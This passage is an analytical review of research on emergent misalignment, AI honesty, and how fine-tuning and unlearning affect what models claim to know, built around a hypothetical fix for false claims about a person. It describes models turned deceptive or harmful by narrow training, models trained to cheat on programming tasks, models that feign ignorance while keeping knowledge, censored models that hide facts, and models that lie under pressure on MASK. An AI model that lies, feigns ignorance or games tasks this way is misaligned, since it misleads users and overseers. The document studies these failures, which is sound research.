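But the toxic persona explains malicious advice better than dishonesty. Strengthening it led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors. Strengthening a component associated with sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. And when OpenAI's researchers trained models to cheat on real programming tasks, the models became more deceptive but showed no broad misalignment on the main test. There may be no single persona behind all these behaviors that a developer could remove to make a model honest.

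*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes a search for such characters before any harmful training. The 14-billion-parameter model processed the same text twice, once after the speaker was described as reckless and once after the same speaker was described as cautious, so any difference in the activations had to come from the description. These differences pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the description-based directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

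These results are good evidence that the directions matter in this one model. But blocking them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment does not show how to teach a model a narrow behaviour without changing its behaviour more broadly.

A different explanation is that the broad lesson is easier to learn than the narrow one. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, credit this argument to Soligo and colleagues, who found that general misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment on one task. Intuitively, a model that gives bad advice only about medicine has to learn to distinguish medical questions from all others, which a model that gives bad advice about everything doesn't need to do.

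Broad misalignment appears later in training than we would expect if the broad lesson were always easier to learn. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training. On average, the last copy with no significant broad misalignment had already learned 93% of the insecure-code task. The broad lesson may instead be the more stable solution, which models drift towards if training continues after they have learned the task. In GPT-4o, lowering the learning rate (the size of each training step) to 3% of the default removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the performance on the task. Training on code, at least, can therefore have mostly narrow effects.

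Li and colleagues reject the persona explanation. They argue that bad behaviour spreads to prompts that the original model represents much like the training data. In 12 combinations of model and training set, they measured how far the activations for each of 822 chatbot prompts lay from the average for the training prompts. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average correlation was −0.73, where −1 would mean that distance perfectly predicted how the answers ranked by harmfulness.

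The format of the training data mattered too. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, misalignment fell by about half on average. They also found no direction in the activations that controlled misalignment in every model. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing a direction taken from the insecure-code version of the same model raised it to 15.28%.

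Their case against personas is weaker. They instructed unmodified models to act evil and found that, on average, the harm in the answers did not depend on how far the prompt was from the training data. They concluded that fine-tuning must work differently from adopting an evil persona. But in one of the four models, Olmo, the correlation between harm and distance was nearly the same for the evil instruction (−0.663) as for fine-tuning (−0.645). A persona could also become more active when a prompt resembles the examples that strengthened it, which would reconcile the two accounts. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that separately fine-tuned models share some machinery. Three of the five top-ranked attention head locations were the same in every model.

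If training a model to stop making false claims about people also teaches it a bad habit, that habit may spread more widely than one learned from code. The distance result suggests this because questions about people are ordinary conversation, as are most of a chatbot's other tasks.

### How quickly honesty returns

OpenAI's researchers could reverse most of the misalignment with very little training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they used secure code to retrain the GPT-4o copy that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that other researchers have also found several ways to realign such models quickly.

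Retraining on health advice may have left part of the problem in place. Afterwards, the model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The researchers suggest that examples from another subject mainly suppress the spread of bad behaviour, while examples from the same subject come closer to reversing what the model first learned. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

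Models can also become less honest after training on data that contains no bad examples. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made up answers to unanswerable questions much more often after fine-tuning on HotpotQA, an ordinary set of factual questions. Training it on examples of honest answers substantially restored its honesty within 60 steps.

A probe trained on the original model to separate answerable from unanswerable questions still worked well on the fine-tuned model. This supports the claim that the fine-tuned model could still recognise what it did not know.

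The speed of recovery is weaker evidence, because 60 steps might also be enough to teach a model to refuse more often. A model that refuses often can still get a fairly high F1 score, one of the paper's two honesty measures. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines every question scores about 67%. On FalseQA, the benchmark used for the 60-step result, a full course of the same honesty training raised the F1 score from 56.5% to 68.6%. But the other measure, how much more often the model declined unanswerable questions than answerable ones, fell from 23.3 to 20.9 points, so the model was declining more questions without getting better at choosing which to decline.

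The paper's own repair method gives stronger evidence that honesty can return. It finds neurons that matter for honesty but not for the new task, restores their weights from before fine-tuning, and makes small adjustments so that they work with the rest of the model. This widened the difference in refusal rates on four of the five benchmarks. For questions about concepts that don't exist, the difference rose from 13.8 to 35.8 points. Accuracy on the HotpotQA task barely changed, at 30.30% compared with 30.65%.

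This repair restores a disposition the model already had, since the crucial weights come from the earlier version. Creating a new disposition is a harder test. A chatbot that has never reliably withheld unfounded claims about strangers has no earlier habit to return to, so training has to connect its internal signs of ignorance to a new kind of answer. Quick recovery from damage is therefore weak evidence of how quickly or broadly a model would learn honesty it had never shown.

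There may be a middle case, in which a model can be more honest than it usually is. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* takes a direction associated with honesty from the original Llama-3.3-70B and adds it to the activations of a copy trained on risky financial advice. This raised the copy's honesty on MASK from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%, well above the original model's 56.3%. Even with the method that reached 79.4%, the copy still gave misaligned answers 24.2% of the time. Adding a direction while a model answers is different from training, but the result suggests that the original model could be considerably more honest.

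### Whether good examples spread as far as bad ones

No one appears to have designed a study to test whether narrow good examples make a model broadly more honest. Such examples would plausibly have little effect. Users already expect an honest assistant to write accurate biographies, so training a model to write them changes little. Knowingly harmful answers are out of character for such an assistant, so training a model to give them requires a larger change.

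The loss formula expresses the argument in rough mathematical terms. Training pushes the model toward the desired answer with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the answer's current probability. When that probability is 90%, the loss is about 0.1 and the push is 0.1. When it is 1%, the loss is about 4.6 and the push is 0.99, almost ten times as strong.

The earlier persona calculation similarly shows that training has much more room to make a mostly candid assistant worse than to make it better. Suppose the candid persona would give a certain accurate answer 90% of the time, and the cover-up persona would give it 60% of the time. Rewarding that answer once lowers the probability of the cover-up persona from 5% to about 3.4%. In the earlier example, rewarding one false denial raised it from 5% to about 72%.

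A corrected biography may also be poor evidence about a model's character. Like a knowledge edit, it changes what the model knows but shows almost nothing about whether the model says what it believes.

Some results fit this hypothesis. As it predicts, good examples have a large effect on a model that has already become misaligned. In the calculation, the same accurate answer lowers the probability of the persona that covers things up by about nine points if that probability starts at 72%, but by less than two if it starts at 5%. Schreiber and Goldstein also found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it, though they caution that those models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

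OpenAI's correct-answer controls are weak evidence on whether narrow training can make a model more honest. Training on correct answers caused no misalignment, but the models' misalignment scores were already near zero, so the test could not have detected an increase in honesty.

The best evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis is that models are far from perfectly honest. Llama-3.3-70B scored only 56.3% on MASK before any damaging training, so good examples have a lot of room to improve it. Hu and colleagues also came close to testing this directly by training Llama-3.1-8B on correct answers as a control. The rate of deception fell from 26.94% to 24.67% for code, 24.00% for mathematics and 22.16% for medicine. These drops amount to only about four to nine answers each, and the mixture with 5% bad medical advice had a lower rate than any of the controls, so the improvement could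 easily be chance. The earlier finding that training on one set of facts made a model more truthful about others also counts against the hypothesis, although truthful answers on a test are not necessarily honest ones.

The hypothesis is more convincing in a narrower form. Good examples probably do little when the model would have given a similar answer anyway, and more when they call for honesty it usually fails to show. Such examples would include admitting ignorance of a half-familiar person's birthday, correcting an accusation built into a user's question, or telling the truth when lying is rewarded. This fits Yang and colleagues' success in teaching models to abstain on new sets of questions, and the small effect of biography training on other subjects. But those studies mostly measured accuracy and abstention, so they can't establish that the models became more honest under pressure.

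### Which fixes resemble the harmful training

An output filter involves no training, so it can't cause this kind of spread. A ROME edit can damage other facts, as the editing studies found, but it contains no examples of an assistant behaving well or badly, so there is no obvious reason for it to change the model's character. Training on documents that state the truth about someone is probably safe too, because reports and profiles describe the world rather than how an assistant treats its users.

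Open refusals also seem safe for honesty, and their main risk is that the model will refuse too much. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, found that training models not to refuse requests on one subject also made them refuse less often on some others, so refusal habits can evidently spread.

Accuracy training resembles OpenAI's correct-answer controls, which did not cause misalignment. The asymmetry argument suggests that it won't make models much more honest in general either, unless the examples include cases where the model would normally guess. Developers also have to keep false statements out of the answers they reward. In OpenAI's experiments, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was wrong, but Hu and colleagues found that Qwen became less honest with far less wrong data. Training on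 biographies full of true facts the model never learned can also teach it to sound certain when it is guessing.

Some unlearning methods use training data that is much more like the harmful data. Jin and colleagues, for example, tested preference training on made-up descriptions of a person. These descriptions are plausible false answers to ordinary questions, much like the subtly wrong advice that made GPT-4o slightly more misaligned than obviously wrong advice did. The training lowered Llama's trivia score, but the model could simply have become less accurate, because the researchers did not test whether it had begun to contradict its own beliefs. Still, a developer who wants a model to stop making false claims about people should be very reluctant to train it on new false claims.

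A false "I don't know" is harder to classify. Like the insecure code, it hides something from the user. But it is short, seems harmless, and often protects someone, so in training a model may learn to classify it as discretion more than deceit.

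## Training a model to say it does not know someone it knows

When a model says "I don't know" about Marta Elling, whether it is being discreet or deceitful depends on what it still has stored about her. Few people would object to a chatbot that keeps quiet about a private engineer, but one way for a developer to get that silence is to train the model to make a false statement about itself. There is good evidence that such training can leave the information in the model, but very little on whether it makes the model less honest about other things.

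### Refusing, not knowing and pretending not to know

Suppose a user asks where Elling works. An open refusal ("I won't discuss private individuals") is honest whether or not the model could name her employer. "I don't know" is true if the model never learned the answer or if training removed it, but it is feigned ignorance if the model would still name the firm elsewhere, such as when completing a sentence about one of her bridges.

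Low confidence falls in between. Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You* quotes a researcher, Bidnick Andreas, who says that a model holding back because it is unsure is not lying or keeping a secret. That seems right for a model that names Elling's employer correctly in two attempts out of ten. The same "I don't know" is false if the model gets the name right every time, though there is no sharp line between these cases.

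A model could also be wrong about what it knows. Training on "I don't know" might affect the components for unfamiliar names that Ferrando and colleagues found, so that the model treats Elling's name as unfamiliar while her details stay in its weights. Its denial would then match the signal from those components but contradict the stored facts. Calling this a lie seems too strong, but the denial would still be false. Experiments on feigned ignorance have not yet distinguished this case from deliberate concealment.

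### What developers ask of a model that withholds information

The two leading developers that publish detailed rules for their models both prefer the open refusal, at least on a natural reading.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. In a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, it says that Claude may keep its reasons for declining to itself but should make clear that it isn't helping, as a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude also shouldn't give a deliberately worse answer while implying that this is the best it can do. Refusing to discuss Elling meets this standard, but falsely saying "I don't know" violates it by presenting a decision not to help as an inability.

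OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) tells the model to be explicit when it cannot fulfil an instruction, with some caveats for privileged information. It also lists inaccurate and damaging information about a person as an example of an error, and suggests expressing uncertainty as one way to reduce the harm. The latest revision appears to be from 18 August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. A model that falsely claims not to know someone is not being clear about its limits.

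OpenAI may leave more room for exceptions. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post about the February 2025 version, lists "Do not lie" as a user-level rule. Under the October 2025 version, users and companies building on OpenAI's models can explicitly override the defaults at that level. If "Do not lie" is still a user-level rule and no other rule prevents it, a company could instruct its chatbot to claim ignorance of certain people. The post also lists a rule to protect people's privacy, so OpenAI accepts that a model may withhold some information.

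Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents describe, so the rules are useful for judging a fix but are not evidence that a particular chatbot's "I don't know" is true.

### Training that hides knowledge

Gu and colleagues tested whether a model is honest about a subject after unlearning it. They define honest unlearning as actually losing the knowledge, admitting that it is gone, and keeping to that admission when a user asks again. The model should also remain as useful and honest as before on everything else. A model is not honest about the forgotten subject if it confidently supplies the forgotten fact, makes up a replacement, or says "I don't know" and then abandons that answer under mild questioning.

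The tests covered hazardous biology and included no questions about particular people, which limits what they can show about a fix for Elling. A field of knowledge has thousands of possible cues, but most questions about Elling contain her name, so a model trained to deny knowing her might do so more consistently than one trained to deny knowing biology.

Gu and colleagues compared nine unlearning methods, using models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. The methods belong to three families:

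- One method, IDK+AP, trains the model to answer questions about the subject with a refusal such as "I don't know".
- Three methods disrupt how the model processes the subject. The best known, RMU, pushes the model's activations towards a random direction whenever it reads text about the subject.
- The other five make the original answers less likely, and include negative preference optimization, the method that did well on fill-in-the-blank sentences about famous people.

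All nine fell short of the definition, in different ways. The model trained with IDK+AP often refused to answer open questions but still did well on multiple-choice questions about the same biology. A model that had lost the knowledge would get about 25% of those right by guessing. Gu and colleagues describe this as masked knowledge, and it is probably the clearest experimental example of feigned ignorance. It also fits Jin and colleagues' results for real people, where a model trained to say "I do not know the answer" could still complete most sentences about them.

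RMU, by contrast, removed much of the knowledge, at least as measured by multiple-choice questions, but the model rarely said it did not know and often made up an answer. A developer who used RMU to remove the stored accusation against Elling could succeed and still end up with a model that invents something else about her.

### Asking a second time

A model might say "I don't know" only because the question resembles its training examples. To check how firmly a model held to this answer, Gu and colleagues followed each refusal with a question about whether it was really sure that it didn't know, and asked for a yes or no. They then calculated

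two-round refusal rate = first-round refusal rate × share of refusals that survive the follow-up.

If a model refuses 800 of 1,000 questions at first and maintains half of those refusals in the second round, its two-round rate is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 400 questions.

The table gives the rates for some of the models. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Model | First-round refusals | Two-round rate | Share that survived |
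|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 1.85% | 1.53% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% | 14% |
| RMU, then training on "I don't know" | 63.41% | 26.17% | 41% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% | 75% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% | 98% |

BLUR is another method that disrupts the model's processing, and ReVa is Gu and colleagues' addition. The survival shares in the first two rows mean little because those models refused so few questions in the first place.

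The third row is perhaps the most surprising. RMU had already removed much of the knowledge, so "I don't know" should usually have been true, yet the model maintained that answer only 41% of the time. Training a model to say it doesn't know evidently doesn't ensure that it will keep giving that answer, even when the answer is true.

ReVa tries to fix this by training the activations instead of the words. RMU's loss is the average of

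‖activation − *cu*‖²,

where *u* is a random direction and *c* sets how far to push. ReVa replaces *u* with *r*, a direction taken from the model's activations on 20 questions that it had declined to answer. The model thus learns to process the forgotten subject in much the same way as questions it already declines. This took about six minutes of training on average, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP, so cost is no reason for a developer to prefer the shallower method.

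A high two-round rate does not prove that a model is honest, because a model that kept all its knowledge and denied it every time would score 100%. Gu and colleagues accept this, describing stable refusal as necessary but not sufficient. If a developer applied ReVa to a model that still had its information about Elling, the model might just learn to feign ignorance more convincingly. It is also unclear how thoroughly RMU removed the biology knowledge, since the researchers did not examine in depth whether further training could bring it back.

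The follow-up question also has a weakness. A "yes" counts as standing by the refusal, so a model that tends to say yes to everything would do well. Gu and colleagues also measured how often each model endorsed its own answers to common-sense questions, where "yes" was again the favourable reply. Of the five models in the table, the one trained on "I don't know" endorsed its own answers least often, and the one with BLUR and ReVa did so most often. Some of the difference in how often these two models stood by their refusals could therefore come from a general tendency to agree.

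### When "I don't know" is just an option on the page

Multiple-choice questions were another way to check whether a model's claim not to know something was true. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", to each question. Several of the methods that make the original answers less likely led models to choose this option very often, which looked like an admission of ignorance.

The researchers then replaced the text of the fifth option with an irrelevant sentence, "I like the weather in California." The models still chose it at a similarly high rate, though a model that had chosen the option for its meaning should have stopped. When the researchers moved the extra option around at random, a model trained with negative preference optimization chose "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.65% of the time, close to the 20% expected from random guessing among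 five options. The training had apparently taught the model to avoid the first four positions, and the researchers had wrongly scored this as self-knowledge.

ReVa did not solve this problem. With RMU and ReVa, the model declined about 61% of open questions but chose "I don't know" for only about 7% of multiple-choice ones, slightly less often than with RMU alone. A developer who tested a fix for Elling only with open questions could easily miss this kind of failure.

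### Models that developers trained to suppress facts

In experiments like these, researchers create the behaviour they want to study. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) instead studies models already in public use. Several Chinese developers train their models to censor political topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. When asked about these topics, the models often refuse to answer, change the subject, leave out important facts or say something false.

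The models in the study mostly misstate or omit facts about the world. This is closely related to feigning ignorance, but the study did not focus on false claims of not knowing. It is still the best available evidence on what happens to knowledge when a developer trains a commercial model to withhold it.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 censored subjects and selected 100 that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model tended to answer badly. They used 10 to develop their methods and the other 90 to test them. To find out what a full answer should contain, they collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1-mini, which does not censor these subjects, and split them into individual facts. They kept a fact only if it appeared in at least three answers and a model from another company confirmed it. This left more than 1,500 facts.

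Several results suggested that the censored models still held many of these facts. The models sometimes gave the right answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Changing the form of the prompt, or putting unrelated exchanges before the question, also made truthful answers more common. None of these methods supplied the missing facts, so the facts must have come from the models themselves.

The models could also recognise their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work and asked whether it was accurate, the censored models judged it almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini did. The researchers also trained probes on pairs of examples that contained the same statement but differed in whether the user had asked for accurate or false information. These probes worked about as well for the smaller of the two main models, but less well for the larger one. The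 researchers take this as further evidence that censored models still represent whether their statements are true, though a probe trained this way might detect deception rather than falsehood.

Asking a model directly about its own statements was less reliable. The smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, reported inaccuracies more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Evidently, a model can judge a text correctly when the text appears to be someone else's and still give a misleading account of its own answer. A person who has complained may therefore learn almost nothing by asking a chatbot whether it told the truth about them.

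The researchers preferred questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully to ones they always refused. This choice makes sense because an occasional right answer shows that the model has the knowledge, but it means the results may apply less to facts that a model never reveals. The questions also concern widely documented events. A model would have seen far less about Elling, so training could more easily remove its knowledge of her by accident.

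### What honesty training recovered

Casademunt and colleagues also fine-tuned the censored models to be more honest, using examples unrelated to the censored subjects. In some examples, the assistant answered honestly even though its instructions encouraged deception. In others, it admitted that it had been deceptive earlier in the conversation.

In the smaller model, the share of facts revealed across ten answers to each question rose from 26% to 73%. A fact counted only if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it. The training examples contained none of these facts. The model also did not simply copy them from an uncensored model, because the researchers generally got better results when censored models generated the training data. The larger model improved less, and no method stopped the false answers completely.

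This result gives some support to the view that honesty can spread between subjects. The developer had trained the model to conceal one group of facts, and honesty training on other subjects led it to reveal many of them. However, the training examples covered a range of deceptive situations, so the result does not show that a narrow set of corrections about people would have the same effect.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca, an ordinary set of chat examples, also made the answers more truthful, although the honesty examples worked better. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that any further training might partly undo the censorship, or that ordinary examples of following instructions might themselves encourage honesty. The first explanation is hard to accept in its simplest form, because training on the same chat questions with answers written by DeepSeek, another censored model, made the answers less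 honest. The content or style of the training answers must also have mattered.

So the rise from 26% to 73% overstates what the model learned about honesty itself. Part of the rise may have come from disrupting fairly fragile censorship. That fragility also adds to the worry that if a model is trained to say "I don't know" instead of repeating a false accusation, later training could bring the accusation back.

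### Whether the pretence spreads to other matters

A trained denial can spread to questions about other people, as "I don't know" did in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Before training, the model knew a lot about those people, so many of the extra denials were probably false too. But a denial can spread this way without the model becoming more willing to lie.

The argument for a wider effect on a model's self-reports rests mostly on DeTure's analogy with the narrow harmful training behind emergent misalignment. Anthropic's constitution gives a reason to take this kind of argument seriously, since it states that teaching Claude even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects on how the model understands itself. In its example, if Claude were taught always to recommend professional help, even when this did not serve the user, it might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than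 about helping people. A model that learns to deny knowing someone to spare its developer a lawsuit could learn something similar about itself. Anthropic's view is an informed judgement about its own models, though, and the constitution does not report an experiment on false denials.

DeTure's data offer only limited support for the wider claim. The study covered 4,595 conversations with 115 models. Each began with a question about what the model would choose to write for its own enjoyment and ended with a survey about its experience of writing. Models that denied having preferences at the start denied having experiences in 52% to 63% of the surveys, compared with 10% to 16% for the rest. Some developers probably train their models to make both denials, which could explain the link more simply than one denial spreading to the other.

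DeTure also found 17 models that rarely denied having preferences but often denied having experiences later in the same conversation. Their denials apparently depended on the kind of question, though both kinds concerned the model's own states. This is some reason to doubt the study's claim that one trained denial automatically makes all of a model's self-reports unreliable.

Gu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test, measuring two kinds of honesty on unrelated material. They measured how often a model endorsed its own answers to common-sense questions, and how well it resisted misleading examples in which the first option was always marked correct. After RMU, further training on "I don't know" lowered the first score from 89.63 to 83.00 but raised the second from 51.60 to 67.47.

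Neither score is a good test of lying, although one might expect both to fall if the training had made the model generally less honest. A model may reject its own answer because it has become more cautious, and it may resist a misleading pattern because it is better at reasoning. RMU had also removed much of the relevant knowledge beforehand, so many of the trained denials were true. Testing the IDK+AP model would have been more informative, because its denials were often false.

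No one appears to have directly tested whether training a model to deny knowing people it knows makes it less honest on unrelated subjects. The training seems likely to make the model's reports about its own knowledge somewhat less reliable, because it rewards false reports of that kind and because saying "I don't know" already spreads easily to other questions. Broader dishonesty, for example about medicine, is possible but less likely to be severe, because "I don't know" is a common and usually harmless answer.

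### The case for a quiet denial

A defender of feigned ignorance could say that the difference between "I can't help with that person" and "I don't know" matters much less to users than to researchers. Someone who looks up Elling learns nothing about her from either reply and will probably treat both as a dead end. Many people say "I don't know" to avoid a subject, and nobody thinks much less of them for it.

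Privacy strengthens this defence, because an open refusal can reveal that there is something to protect. When ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer", users searched for other blocked names and speculated about why each was on the list. If a chatbot declined to discuss Elling but answered questions about her colleagues, a curious user might guess that she had complained and start looking for the accusation. Saying "I don't know her" would attract less attention.

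The privacy argument justifies silence, and a model can stay silent without saying anything false about itself. A developer could train it to say "I don't give details about private individuals" whether or not it has any. That answer is true in both cases, and it doesn't reveal which names the model recognises or who has complained. However, the model would also refuse some harmless questions, and the developer would need a workable way to decide who counts as private. Refusing to discuss a public figure would still suggest that the person had complained, but the developer could limit the refusal to the disputed claim.

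Users also do not always treat the two answers alike. An employer checking Elling's record might take "I don't know of any misconduct" as mild reassurance, but would learn nothing from a refusal. If Elling asked what the model had stored about her and it falsely answered that it had nothing, the fix would mislead the person it was meant to help. She might then drop a complaint that was still justified.

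The defence also leaves out how much users need the phrase to be literally true. Much research on hallucination tries to get models to admit when they lack an answer, so that people know to look elsewhere. If a chatbot uses the same phrase when it has been told not to answer, users can no longer tell whether it lacks the information or is withholding it.

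## Experiments that would tell honesty from suppression

Most studies of fixes test one or two methods on one kind of question, and each study uses different models and asks about different people. A fairer comparison would use different methods to fix false claims about the same people in copies of the same model, then ask every copy the same questions. No one appears to have published such an experiment, although most of its parts already exist.

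### One model, nine copies

The researchers would need an open model, so that they could change its weights, and a few hundred people about whom it makes false claims. Some of these people should be real and others invented, like Marta Elling. The researchers would use synthetic documents to teach the model true facts and a false accusation about each invented person. They would then know exactly what the model had learned about these people, and they would not risk smearing anyone real. But implanted claims may be easier to remove than claims from the original training, so a result that held only for invented people would be much less convincing.

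Six copies would each get one fix: an output filter, an open refusal, a trained "I don't know", unlearning, a knowledge edit or accuracy training. Three more would be controls:

- An untreated copy.
- A copy fine-tuned on a similar amount of unrelated data. Ordinary chat examples made censored Chinese models more truthful, so a change after a fix could come from fine-tuning of any kind.
- A copy trained to say "I don't know" about people it has never heard of. It practises the same words as the copy that denies knowing Elling, but its denials are true.

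The filtered copy has the same weights as the untreated one, so it is useful for checking the tests. The filter doesn't affect questions about drug doses, so any difference between the two copies on those questions is noise.

The researchers would then test all nine copies at each level of reach.

| Level | What the researchers would ask |
|---|---|
| Same claim, reworded | Whether Elling lost her licence, in new wordings, other languages and sentences with a blank |
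| Consequences of the claim | Whether Elling may sign off the plans for a bridge |
| Other people | Facts about people whom no fix covered, some famous and some barely known |
| Other subjects | Drug doses, court rulings and dates, in both short and long answers |
| Honesty in general | Facts the copy demonstrably knows, when it has a reason to misstate them, and questions about its own knowledge |

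If the suppression view is right, the treated copies should do about as well at the last three levels as the copy trained on unrelated data. If the spread view is right, the copy with accuracy training should invent fewer drug doses and contradict its own beliefs less often. If the harm view is right, the copy that falsely denies knowing people should become less honest than the copy whose denials are true. Both of those copies might say "I don't know" too often, so a difference between them would be good evidence that it matters whether the denial is false.

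The sufficiency view is about what a developer owes the complainant, so no experimental result could refute it. A result could still affect which fix a supporter of that view would choose.

The researchers should also fine-tune every copy briefly on ordinary chat data and repeat the tests. If the accusation against Elling came back, the fix would have only hidden it.

### How abstention can look like accuracy

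Suppose researchers ask a model 100 questions about people before and after a fix. The last row of the table shows the expected results if the original model withheld 55 of its 90 answers at random.

| | Correct | False | Abstained | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 60 | 30 | 10 | 66.7% |
| After the fix | 25 | 10 | 65 | 71.4% |
| Withholding at random | 23.3 | 11.7 | 65 | 66.7% |

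False claims fall by two thirds, from 30 to 10, and a developer could truthfully call that a large improvement. But the model also loses 35 of its 60 correct answers, and the share of its answers that are right rises only from 67% to 71%. If it had kept a random 35 of its original 90 answers, about 12 would have been false, so the fix avoids fewer than two more false claims than random abstention would. Perfect detection of its own errors would have let the model keep all 60 correct answers and abstain on the other 40 questions.

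Whether the change is an improvement depends on how harmful a false claim is. If each correct answer earns one point and each false claim loses *k* points, the score goes from 60 − 30*k* to 25 − 10*k*, which is an improvement only if *k* is greater than 1.75. *k* is probably lower than that for a wrong birthday, but clearly higher for a false criminal accusation.

These counts don't show whether the abstentions are honest either. Suppose the fixed model answers "I don't know" in all 65 abstentions but can still complete sentences with 30 of the 35 facts it used to state correctly. The fix has removed 20 false claims about people and added 30 false claims about the model's own knowledge. Researchers therefore need to report correct, false and withheld answers separately, and to test whether the model can still produce the facts when it abstains.

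OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives a real example of much better abstention on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. When the newer model answered, it was right about 46% of the time, compared with 24% for the older one. If o4-mini had abstained on 52% of the questions at random, it would have answered only about 12% of all the questions correctly. The newer model was evidently selective about when to answer, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell which part of the training was responsible.

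### How many questions the experiment needs

With too few questions, chance alone could produce an apparent effect. If two copies each answer *n* questions and give false answers at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the standard error of the difference (roughly, how much it would typically vary by chance) is

√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

If false answers fall from 30% to 20% with 400 questions per copy, the standard error of the difference is √(0.21/400 + 0.16/400), or about 0.030. The fall of 0.10 is about 3.3 standard errors. If the fix had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur in about one in 1,000 experiments. With 100 questions per copy, the same fall would be about 1.6 standard errors, which is weak evidence.

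The stricter threshold is useful because comparing eight copies with the untreated one at each of five levels makes 40 comparisons. With a 5% significance threshold, the researchers would expect about two false alarms even if no fix had any effect.

Smaller effects need far more questions. Detecting a fall from 30% to 25% at 3.3 standard errors would take about 1,700 questions per copy. The improvement in the abstention example, from 66.7% to 71.4%, is even harder to detect because the fixed model answers so few questions. With 400 questions per copy, it would be only about one standard error. So a study could easily have enough questions to show that false claims fell, but too few to show whether the model had become better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

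The formula also treats every question as independent, but the model may get most questions about one person right and most about another wrong. If the 400 questions consist of 20 about each of 20 people, even a correlation of 0.1 between answers about the same person would reduce the 3.3 standard errors to about 1.9. Asking a few questions about each of many people is better.

Results also vary between training runs, as they did in Schreiber and Goldstein's repeated runs on insecure code. The researchers should therefore repeat each fix several times, because asking one trained model more questions wouldn't measure that variation.

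### Comparing what a model says with what it believes

The MASK benchmark already provides part of a test for the fifth level. *The MASK Benchmark*, by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, describes 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each is built around a checkable proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

The researchers first put the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, for instance by having it draft a press statement for someone the truth would embarrass. They then ask it about the same proposition three times in neutral terms to find out what it believes. For yes-or-no questions, they add two indirect questions whose answers should agree with the direct one. They record a belief only if the model's answers are consistent. A second language model reduces each reply to a definite value, such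 as "above 5%", and software compares the values. A statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the recorded belief, whether or not that belief is correct. The automatic verdict agreed with the researchers' own 86.4% of the time on 150 examples they labelled by hand.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models from 2025 and earlier. Among ten leading models, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but to lie more often under pressure. Computing power had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy (1 would mean the two orders match perfectly) and −0.60 with honesty.

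Part of the decline in honesty comes from the scoring. The honesty score is the percentage of examples without a lie, so an example counts as honest even if the model evades the question or has no settled belief. The smallest Llama 3.2 model told the truth in 13.9% of examples and lied in 13.1%, so it scored 86.9. Claude 3.7 Sonnet told the truth in 47.6% and lied in 26.6%, so it scored 73.4. The small model scored higher mainly because it evaded the question or had no settled belief in the other 73% of examples.

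When Ren and colleagues left out examples where a model had no belief, the correlation between scale and honesty stayed negative but weakened. The correlation disappeared on a stricter test that ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted even one lie as a failure. These results support the claim that larger models weren't more honest, but are weaker evidence that scale makes models dishonest. The researchers attribute much of the difference between models to design and fine-tuning.

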